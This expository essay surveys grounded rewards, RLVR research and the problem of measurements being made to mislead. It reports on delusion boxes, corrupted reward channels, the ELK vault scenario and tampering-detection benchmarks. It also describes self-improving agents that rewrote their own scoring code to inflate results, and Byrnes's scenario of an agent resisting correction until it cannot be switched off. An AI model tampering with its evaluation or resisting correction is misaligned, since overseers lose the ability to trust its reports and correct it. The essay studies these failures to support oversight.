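Silver and Sutton argue that an agent's rewards should be grounded, meaning that they come from the environment and measure the effects of the agent's actions. An agent that tutors a language student could use the student's exam results, and one that designs materials could use tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is reporting a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is judging it in advance.

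Finally, the agent should plan with a world model, which learns to predict the consequences of each action. The health agent might predict how recommending a local gym would affect a user's heart rate, then correct the model if the prediction was wrong. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for such thinking, and they admit that agents that abandon it may be harder to interpret.

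### Why a rater's judgement sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton use the term "human prejudgement" for ratings that people give before seeing the consequences. They argue that such ratings usually limit how well a system can perform, because it can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.

Suppose an AI system learns to choose marathon training plans from a coach's ratings. Plan A would take five minutes off a runner's time and plan B would take off eight, but the coach expects six minutes from A and three from B. The system will settle on A, and more ratings will only make it more certain to do so, because they repeat the coach's mistake. If it learned from finishing times instead, it would eventually settle on B, provided that some runners tried it.

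A system trained on human judgement is limited by what raters can recognize as good, which is often more than they can do themselves. A coach, for example, might see at once that an unfamiliar plan is good. Raters can also run the code or look up the figures before they give a score, and then part of the reward depends on the facts. The case for learning from consequences is strongest for ideas that look wrong until someone tries them.

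Silver and Sutton apply the point about ratings to inherited ways of thinking as well. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect an agent without this contact with the world to become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

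Their list of possible grounded signals is broad, though, and includes profit, stock prices and likes. A like count reliably shows how many people liked a post, but a false post can get many likes. They also allow measurements from a materials simulator, which depend on equations that people wrote. If the equations are wrong about some alloy, the agent will learn the same error. A signal can therefore be grounded in their sense and still leave a large specification gap.

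### AlphaProof: from 100,000 proofs to 100 million

Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs for Lean to check, so the reward needs no human rater. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Training went as follows:

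1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement.
3. Lean checked the result, and training on each verified proof made the model better at finding the next one, so that it could move on to harder problems.

AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. Silver and Sutton report that it then generated a hundred million more. Nobody had to read them to know that they were valid. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, since a proof of the mistranslated statement could still be correct.

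AlphaProof is a clear case of a model learning mostly from whether a checker accepts its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and later systems have done better. The conditions were easier than the students' because people translated the problems into Lean by hand and the slowest solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, generating variations of each problem and learning from proving them until it could solve the original.

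AlphaProof also learned from human text, which was used to pretrain its language model and supplied the million problems it worked from. Lean checked whether its attempts were correct.

Consulting Lean also takes unusually little time and money. If each of the hundred million checks had been a one-hour laboratory experiment, running them in sequence would have taken more than 11,000 years. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a panel discussion on this problem. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, but that experiments on a real physical system always take time and money. Some experiments also go badly wrong. Another physicist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, described using reinforcement learning to steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider, where a mistake could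 melt the beam pipe. Silver, who was on the panel, agreed that reinforcement learning should be used where mistakes are small enough to learn from.

### A language model in a text world

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) shows on a small scale what acting can add to a model that has learned from text. Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, acted in a simulated room full of objects. The model read a description of what was in view and a goal, such as going to a certain object or unlocking a door. It then chose one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "pick up", according to the probability it assigned to each as a continuation of the text. It earned a reward for reaching the goal, and training made successful choices more likely.

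Flan-T5 reached about 80% of its goals after 250,000 steps and about 90% after 600,000. A version of the same network without most of its pretraining still reached less than 20% of them after 1.5 million steps. Pretraining on text had taught Flan-T5 enough about words like "key" and "door" to make trial and error practical.

On the simplest task, the model that had learned by acting succeeded 82% of the time. A copy trained to imitate a bot that never failed succeeded 73% of the time, though the margins of error just touch. The copy was trained only on the bot's perfect routes, which may have left it unprepared for its own mistakes.

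The feedback taught the model the effects of particular words in one small world, and most of that knowledge did not carry over to other words for the same actions. The model did fairly well when the researchers gave the objects invented names. But when they replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", its success rate fell to 12%. In French it succeeded 2% of the time on a task where random choices succeed 30% of the time. Flan-T5 is tiny and old, so a current model would probably generalize much better, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that contact with one environment grounds a model's language in general.

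### A reward that users can adjust

A marathon time or a valid proof is a clear goal, but most of what people want from an assistant is harder to measure. An agent that maximized a single signal, such as the number of steps a user takes, would soon give bad advice. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines many signals and changes in response to what users say about the results. They describe it in words, which amount to two nested optimization problems:

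$$\max_{\phi}\; F(\pi_\phi) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the signals measured at time $t$, such as heart rate and hours of sleep. The reward function $r_\phi$ turns them into one number, and its settings $\phi$ determine how much each signal counts. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions. On the inner level, the agent finds the policy that earns the most reward. On the outer level, the system adjusts the settings to increase $F$, the satisfaction that users report.

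Suppose a user asks an agent for help getting fitter, and the reward at first depends mostly on step count. The agent recommends long daily walks, and after two weeks the user complains of sore knees. The system then gives less weight to steps and more to sleep and resting heart rate, so a little feedback from the user changes what the agent learns from thousands of sensor readings.

Silver and Sutton think an adjustable reward could make agents safer than systems with a fixed goal. They cite the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. An adjustable reward could change at the first signs of human concern, long before that point. They also expect physical experiments to slow any runaway self-improvement, because a drug trial takes time however clever the agent is. They acknowledge that autonomous agents with long-term goals leave people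 fewer opportunities to step in, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

The design therefore still relies on human judgement at the top level. Silver and Sutton can reply that users judge results they have experienced, whereas a rater predicts them. That reply works for a sore knee, but the results of a pension plan arrive in thirty years, so a user who is satisfied with the plan today is prejudging it just as an expert would.

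### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees that future AI will probably learn the way Silver and Sutton describe. But in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for controlling it would fail.

Byrnes points out that for every signal named in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an agent could get a high score more easily by doing something people don't want. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. A capable enough agent could also raise its user feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user. Changing how the signals are weighted doesn't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behavior. Byrnes compares the set of possible reward functions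 to a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which a sophisticated method for choosing where to stand is no use.

Byrnes expects that correcting an agent when it misbehaves, as developers do now, will keep working for a good while and then fail. An agent that plans well enough will treat possible correction as an obstacle, and might behave well until nobody can switch it off. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that the agent lets people change its reward in time.

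Another part of the objection is that human text teaches behavior as well as facts. Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly decent toward people because they picked up human habits of behavior by imitating human writing. An agent that learned everything from rewards would lack those habits. Unless somebody wrote a reward that made kindness valuable in itself, the agent would be kind only when kindness led to other rewards. If Byrnes is right, replacing human data with experience removes a source of good behavior as well as a source of error about the world.

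Byrnes offers no solution, though he thinks one probably exists. The conclusion that every reward in the set is dangerous rests on imagined cases with extremely capable agents, and nobody can yet test it directly. One commenter on the essay suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks isn't very capable. Byrnes replied that developers would fix the obvious cheating, but with the same trial-and-error correction that he expects to fail later. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. Sutton has been less worried, and asked in a talk why people feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself confidently predicts what such AIs will be able to do.

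So far the proposal has no worked-out reward function that critics could examine. Byrnes asked for one in pseudocode. Until someone writes one, the claim that user feedback would catch a bad reward in time remains unsupported.

### Whether RLVR teaches anything new

AlphaProof suggests that training with a checker can take a model well beyond its human examples. Researchers disagree about whether this also holds for RLVR, the more common training in which a language model answers questions and a program marks the answers. If RLVR only brings out abilities that the model already learned in pretraining, then more of what these models can do comes from text.

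Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

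Suppose a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. After RLVR, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt score rises from 3.5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning on 25 very hard problems that an original model had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't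 seem to explain the result. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve problems that had been out of its reach.

This limit exists because RLVR reinforces the attempts that did better than the others, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this obstacle. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find problems at the edge of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of those, followed by ordinary RLVR, and ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while plain RLVR lowered it by half a point. So the limit can move, but this method needed a teacher's text to get started.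 AlphaProof dealt with the same obstacle without a teacher, by making up easier variations of a problem and practicing on those.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making a model better at simple steps until it can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem on about 35% of attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, since the model could already do each step some of the time.

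RLVR can make a model more accurate without giving it new ideas, so the result of Yue and colleagues matters less for the question of truth than it first appears. A model that gives the right answer in 2% of its attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempts are right. The model learned its candidate answers from text, and the checker picks out the correct one, much as running `round(2.5)` on the user's own machine picks between two answers that both appear on the web. If the right answer never comes up, however, RLVR has nothing to select.

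These experiments used small models and short training runs, so they are weak evidence of how far the much larger runs behind current frontier models can go. Yue and colleagues suggest that what is missing may be interaction over many turns, in which a model acts, sees the result and tries something else. Silver and Sutton propose something similar. A better test of their view would use problems that the original model never solves in thousands of attempts, and would train the model without a teacher's solutions. If the model then solved these problems, it could not have learned to do so by copying worked answers.

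### Silver's and Sutton's own work in 2026

Both men now lead companies built on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Four of its six new cofounders are former DeepMind colleagues. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

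Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

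Silver's plan goes further than the evidence from language and mathematics supports. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, his investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" meant to discover all its knowledge through experience, with no pretraining. AlphaProof started from a pretrained model, and in the text world of Carta and colleagues, the network without most of its pretraining barely learned. The best support for learning without pretraining comes from games such as Go, where the rules are fixed and a program can play millions of matches against itself. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the systems that mastered those games never progressed from simulation to open-ended real-world problems.

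## The case that measurements can be made to mislead

In Byrnes's example, an agent attaches a fitness tracker to a paint shaker. The tracker still counts shakes accurately, but the count no longer depends on whether anyone went for a walk. A reading is an anchor for truth only while the fact being measured determines it, and an agent that acts in the world may be able to break that connection. Researchers worked out the basic argument years before chatbots became a concern.

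### An agent that can choose its own inputs

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the observation the environment sends at step $t$, $d_t$ is a program the agent chooses as part of its action, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would change the program.

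A reinforcement learning agent would use the box constantly, because its reward arrives as part of the observation and the box can set it to the maximum. An agent with a fixed goal would do the same if it judges success by its observations, since it can use the box to produce the ones that count as success. An agent that aims to predict its inputs would use the box to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it gains most from observations it could not have predicted, and the output of its own program contains no new information about the environment.

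A reinforcement learning agent can start using the box before it is sure that the box exists. If $\bar{r}$ is the average reward it expects without the box, it will start by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar{r})$. This threshold is about 67% for an average reward of 0.5 and about 91% for 0.9, because the agent then has less to gain from the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment also modify the agent's code. A reinforcement learning agent that can set its reward to the maximum has only its code to protect, so under some simplifying conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival.

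These agents are idealizations that no computer could run, and most of the paper's arguments are informal. They also assume that the box is available and easy to use. But they explain why the problem affects any agent whose success depends only on its inputs, not just agents that seek rewards.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the agent's goals over its model of the environment as a remedy. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward signal.) An agent whose goal is to keep a diamond safe would then gain nothing from a picture of the diamond, because its model would still include the theft. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one also has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. Somebody must also find the part of a learned model that represents the diamond,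 which is much harder than it sounds.

### When any reward might be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in mathematical form. Every state $s$ of the world has a true reward, $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C_s$ describes what happens to the reward signal in that state. If the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. This covers software bugs, broken sensors and deliberate tampering alike.

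In their example, a household robot finds that it gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the sensor that measures its reward short-circuits there. Suppose the robot also gets a reading of 0.8 for baking cakes in the kitchen. The table gives two explanations of these readings, and in each the reading from one location is wrong.

| Place | Observed reward | True reward if the shower reading is wrong | True reward if the kitchen reading is wrong |
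|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the robot always stays in the shower, it loses 0.8 per step under the first explanation and nothing under the second. If it always bakes cakes, the losses are reversed. If it splits its time equally, it loses 0.4 per step under either explanation, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. The readings fit both explanations equally well, and taking more of them in the same two places won't help tell which is right.

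Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this in a no-free-lunch theorem. For every possible world there is another in which each true reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$ and the corruption is different, so that the readings are the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, and whatever reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

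This result assumes that any kind of corruption is possible, so the readings have no fixed connection to the truth, and Everitt and colleagues don't find it surprising. Their next theorem is more troubling because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt and at least half of the states where corruption is possible have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Under these assumptions, even an agent that treats the reading only as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as possible.

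The agent fails because it can learn about a state only while in it. If the shower breaks the sensor, the robot never gets a reading of the shower from a working sensor. Everitt and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if the agent can get feedback about one state while it is in another, which they call decoupled feedback. Suppose the robot gets one report about the shower in each of three other rooms, and at most one of those rooms garbles reports. At least two of the three reports are then right, so the majority gives the true reward.

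In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state when it receives reports about it from more than $2q$ states, or from one state that is known to be safe. The agent must be able to reach those states, and the corruption must depend on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report describes.

Two of the paper's examples of decoupled feedback come from people: stories, which describe the value of situations the agent isn't in, and occasional careful human evaluation. Human judgement may limit what a system can learn, as Silver and Sutton argue, but a fault in one situation, such as a short circuit in the shower, doesn't change what people have already written about that situation.

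The paper's other remedy is to make the agent optimize less hard. Suppose 1,000 states give a high reading and 10 of those readings are corrupt. An agent that searches for the highest reading may end up in a corrupt state, while an agent that picks at random from the 1,000 does so only 1% of the time. This works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### The vault and the diamond

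Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, consider a system that already has the relevant information inside it. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with many locks, traps and other devices, too complicated for people to operate. A camera shows the room. The system works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show.
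2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search goes through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best.

Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave a fake on the pedestal or a picture in front of the camera. The footage looks equally good in both cases, so nothing makes the search favor the plans that protect the diamond.

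Accurate prediction can require the predictor to distinguish the diamond from a picture of it. A thief might put up a screen with a picture of the diamond, and the screen might later rip. To predict the rip, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues say that, in this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They want to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

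The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. But at least two different reporters would fit that training data. The direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the plan and the predicted footage.

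| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only situations like those in the first two rows, so both reporters get the same score, a tie that comes from camera footage this time instead of text. No amount of extra footage of those situations would break the tie. Correct labels for the third row would, but nobody can produce them from the footage, and the reporter was supposed to spare people from having to find out some other way. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

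In the earlier experiments, the probes that learned to track Alice's opinion instead of the answer had the same weakness on a small scale. People could easily find reviews that Alice was wrong about, but the troublesome cases in the vault are by definition the ones people can't recognize.

### Two remedies and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed remedy by looking for a conceivable situation in which it would fail. One proposal is to get better labels from the person who operates the vault and so knows what happened. The operator tries to fool an observer who watches the footage, then labels the result. If the operator exploits a software flaw that the observer never thinks of, the observer's answer is wrong and the operator's label is right, so a reporter that imitates the observer would lose points.

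The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. A reporter that checks the footage and the plan for signs of all 100 will match the operator's labels every time. But it will miss an attack that exploits a property of transistors no human understands, and no operator can stage such an attack for the training data. AI assistants could help the operator invent better attacks, but then the reporter might imitate a person with those assistants, and the labels would still be limited to what the people and their assistants can understand.

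A second proposal, by Sam Marks, came from a contest that the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022. The center's *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Marks suggested that training penalize large changes in the answers when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and the footage no longer reveals it. What happens in the room hardly differs between the last two attempts, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answer to both, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

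The penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural choice is the change in the predictor's internal state. A predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences is a counterexample. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too, and the penalty would no longer favor it.

These counterexamples are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce the human simulator. The center rejects any remedy that fails in even one conceivable case, because it wants a method that works however capable AI becomes. Someone who only needs a method for next year's models could reasonably accept a lower standard. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

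### Testing whether tampering can be detected

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies part of the problem experimentally, using four datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. When all the measurements are yes, the example is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't.

| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive |
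|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Lines of Python that test a simulated vault for the shine, hardness and name of a diamond | Code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two tests |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits of an AI's profits would find | The AI in the story forges a bank website and transaction records |
| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains positive emotion, a prediction and a film reference | The editor added all three, but not because the text met the condition in question |
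| Function correctness | Results of several test cases | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Strictly speaking, the last example isn't tampering, because the tests are intact and merely too weak.

A detector may learn from a trusted set of easy examples, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set without correct labels, where some measurements are wrong. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

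The detector that did best on the stories and the edited texts uses disagreement between measurements. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe on its activations to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones in which some measurements were positive and others negative. Such disagreement often means that tampering partly succeeded. If the probe has learned to recognize tampering from the activations, it should also detect cases where tampering fully succeeded.

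On the diamond dataset, this and three other techniques clearly beat the simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the correct labels. On the stories, the best technique was useful but far from perfect, and it helped less on the edited texts. Some baselines scored below 0.5 on the stories because they rated the fakes higher. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

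Roger and colleagues give two reasons why detecting tampering may be easier than getting a model to reveal whatever it knows. First, failed tampering attempts leave evidence, such as two sensors that disagree. Second, measurements usually agree for the same reason in easy and hard cases, which is that the diamond is there. Tampering makes them agree for a different reason, and a detector might find that difference inside the model. Both reasons apply only when there is more than one measurement. The first also requires tampering to fail sometimes, and the two datasets with the weakest results contain no strong evidence from failed attempts.

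The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, and no model was trying to evade the detectors, so the results are weak evidence about a system that learns from being caught.

### What has been tried since

The search for truth through consistency, described earlier, is another attempt to read a model's knowledge from its activations. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces a later research project, says the most common approach is still some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

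Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested a more direct approach, in which language models inspect code changes. A model inserted pairs of edits into real changes, one that tampered with the results and a harmless one in the same place. When asked about particular lines, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time. When it had to find the edits itself, GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. A much smaller model trained for the task found 83.4% of the tampering but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, which makes it nearly useless on its own.

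These scores are good, but the auditors could read every line of the change. In the vault case, people can see the plan and still not understand what it does.

### Agents that changed their own scoring

Wang, Zhang and Shao also examined tampering that nobody had planted. Some AI agents improve themselves by repeatedly rewriting their harness, the code around a language model that runs it, scores it, records the results and selects the version to keep. If an agent can edit the scoring code, it can raise its score without getting better. In the paper's example, a two-line edit replaces the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

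The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper auditor, to examine published runs of four self-improving agents and one automated research system. The share of iterations in which it flagged at least one case of tampering ranged from 18% for AFlow to 85% for ADAS. Not all of these edits changed how the agent was scored. In the HyperAgents system, about 59% of the 425 findings were edits that did.

The exact rates are uncertain. In testing, Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, nearly half of iterations with ten harmless edits would get at least one false alarm. Real edits probably cause fewer false alarms than the test's harmless ones, because the researchers had matched those to the tampering. Wang and colleagues also judged edits only by what they did, so their count can include honest programming mistakes.

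The final best version of HyperAgents had inherited an average of 5.2 flagged edits from its ancestors, and that of another system, DGM, had inherited 3.5. Some of these edits were made in the first ten iterations and remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. This can happen without any agent intending to deceive, because an edit that inflates the score makes its version more likely to be selected, and the next version inherits the edit.

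### A false meter reading on a power grid

Someone outside a system can also falsify its readings. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an agent that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. A language model explained each action to a human operator in a sentence. For ten hourly steps, the researchers shifted the agent's demand readings by 600 megawatts, as an attacker with access to a meter might. The agent weighs each new reading against its existing estimate, so the estimate moved less than the readings did, by at most 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity.

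The language models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini wrote 30 explanations during the attack, none of which mentioned anything suspicious. At the last step, for example, GPT-4o described the agent's response to the false reading as routine.

The prompt's instructions to focus on practical implications, "not the math", and to explain why the agent had acted as it did made this outcome more likely. The models are also old, and the researchers tested only one size of shift.

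There is also a simpler reason for the silence. At the last step the false reading was 480 megawatts above the forecast, while the agent's average error in normal operation was about 403. A real rise in demand could have produced the same numbers, and each explanation covered only one step, so even a careful expert might have had no grounds for an alarm. Raval and colleagues suggest giving the explaining model a second demand estimate from an independent source, but they haven't tested this.

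### Whether more sensors solve the problem

Most engineers would ask for a second source of readings rather than rely on one camera to guard a diamond. A theft also changes the weight on the pedestal, opens a door and leaves the thief with a diamond to sell. To hide it, a system would have to interfere with every sensor at once and make the false readings consistent, and one mistake would reveal the theft. This is the strongest practical answer to the argument that measurements can be made to mislead, and the detector that uses disagreement between measurements depends on it.

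The theorem about decoupled feedback shows that if a system can corrupt at most two sensors, five are enough, because the majority will be right. But adding sensors helps only if the number that the system can corrupt doesn't grow with them. If all the sensors send their readings through one server, whoever controls the server controls every reading, however many sensors there are. The self-improving agents could rewrite the code that scored them, recorded the scores and selected the winner, so another benchmark run by the same code would have added very little protection. An overseer should therefore count the separate things that would have to go wrong for the measurements to mislead, which may be far fewer than the sensors.

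The theorem also allows for a single report from a source known to be safe, which may be easier to arrange. For example, someone could walk into the vault and look. Christiano and colleagues treat that person as one more sensor, and worry about an AI that could incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself. The evidence from current systems falls far short of supporting this scenario, though forging a report would be a more ambitious form of the same tampering as overwriting the score.

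They have two other objections to relying on many sensors. The approach may stop working once systems are capable enough, and it leaves people installing more and more equipment to protect the diamond from their own AI. The first objection is right in principle, since no number of sensors is guaranteed to work against every possible system. But an overseer can't use it to determine whether six sensors are enough for a system in use today.

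An experiment could test whether adding sensors still prevents deception as agents become more capable. Researchers would train agents of increasing ability in a simulated environment where tampering is possible and raises the reward. They would vary the number of sensors and how much equipment the sensors share. They would also keep one extra sensor that the agents could neither affect nor learn about during training, and use it to measure how often the other sensors all falsely indicated success. If these fake positives became rare as independent sensors were added, and stayed rare as the agents became more capable, the case for many sensors would be strong. If more capable agents learned to corrupt the sensors together, adding more would only delay the problem.

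The hidden sensor would also provide the labels that the vault lacks. Researchers could train a reporter only on easy cases, then test it on tampering that people had failed to notice. If the reporter kept answering correctly, that would be the best evidence so far that a model can be trained to state what it knows. Both tests would cover only facts that the hidden sensor can measure and agents no more capable than the ones tested.

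## What running code and using tools settles

When a chatbot uses a calculator or a Python sandbox, usually nobody is tampering with anything, unlike in the case of the AI guarding the vault. The question is then how much the model and its user can learn from an accurate result.

*CRITIC* (2023), an early method for correcting a model's answers with tools, set out the basic loop:

1. The model writes an answer.
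2. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and uses the result to criticize the answer.
3. If the criticism finds nothing wrong, the loop ends. Otherwise the model revises its answer and returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.

Coding agents work in much the same way. They edit a program, run some tests, read the errors and edit again.

### Revising with and without outside feedback

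A model could also check its answer by rereading it, without using a tool. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

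| | GPT-3.5, mathematics | GPT-3.5, common sense | GPT-4, mathematics | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| After two rounds without feedback | 74.7 | 41.8 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| With the answer key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 85.5 |

Without feedback, the models couldn't identify which answers needed changing, and on the mathematics problems GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The answer key prevented this, but it also made the test easier. Each common-sense question has five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would have raised GPT-3.5's score to about 88%. Most of its gain could therefore have come from being told to try again. Someone with an answer key wouldn't need the model, so the last row shows how much a perfect check would help rather than how much a real tool does.

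Those models are obsolete, and later results are more mixed. In *RefineBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models gained little from five rounds of revising alone but improved a lot when they received specific feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains both when models revised alone and when they consulted outside resources, though the gains were steadier with outside resources. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the value of unaided revision depends on the task. For instance, a model can check a sonnet's length by counting the lines again, but rereading a wrong birthday gives it no new information.

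The difference between models is clear in a recent comparison by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*. They had two models revise faulty programs for 30 problems from a programming contest, up to eight times each. In one condition the model saw only its previous program. In another it also got a verdict and a diagnosis from Arbiter, a separate model that runs the program in a sandbox and searches for an input that breaks it. These are average scores out of 100, combined across the contest's difficulty levels:

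| | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
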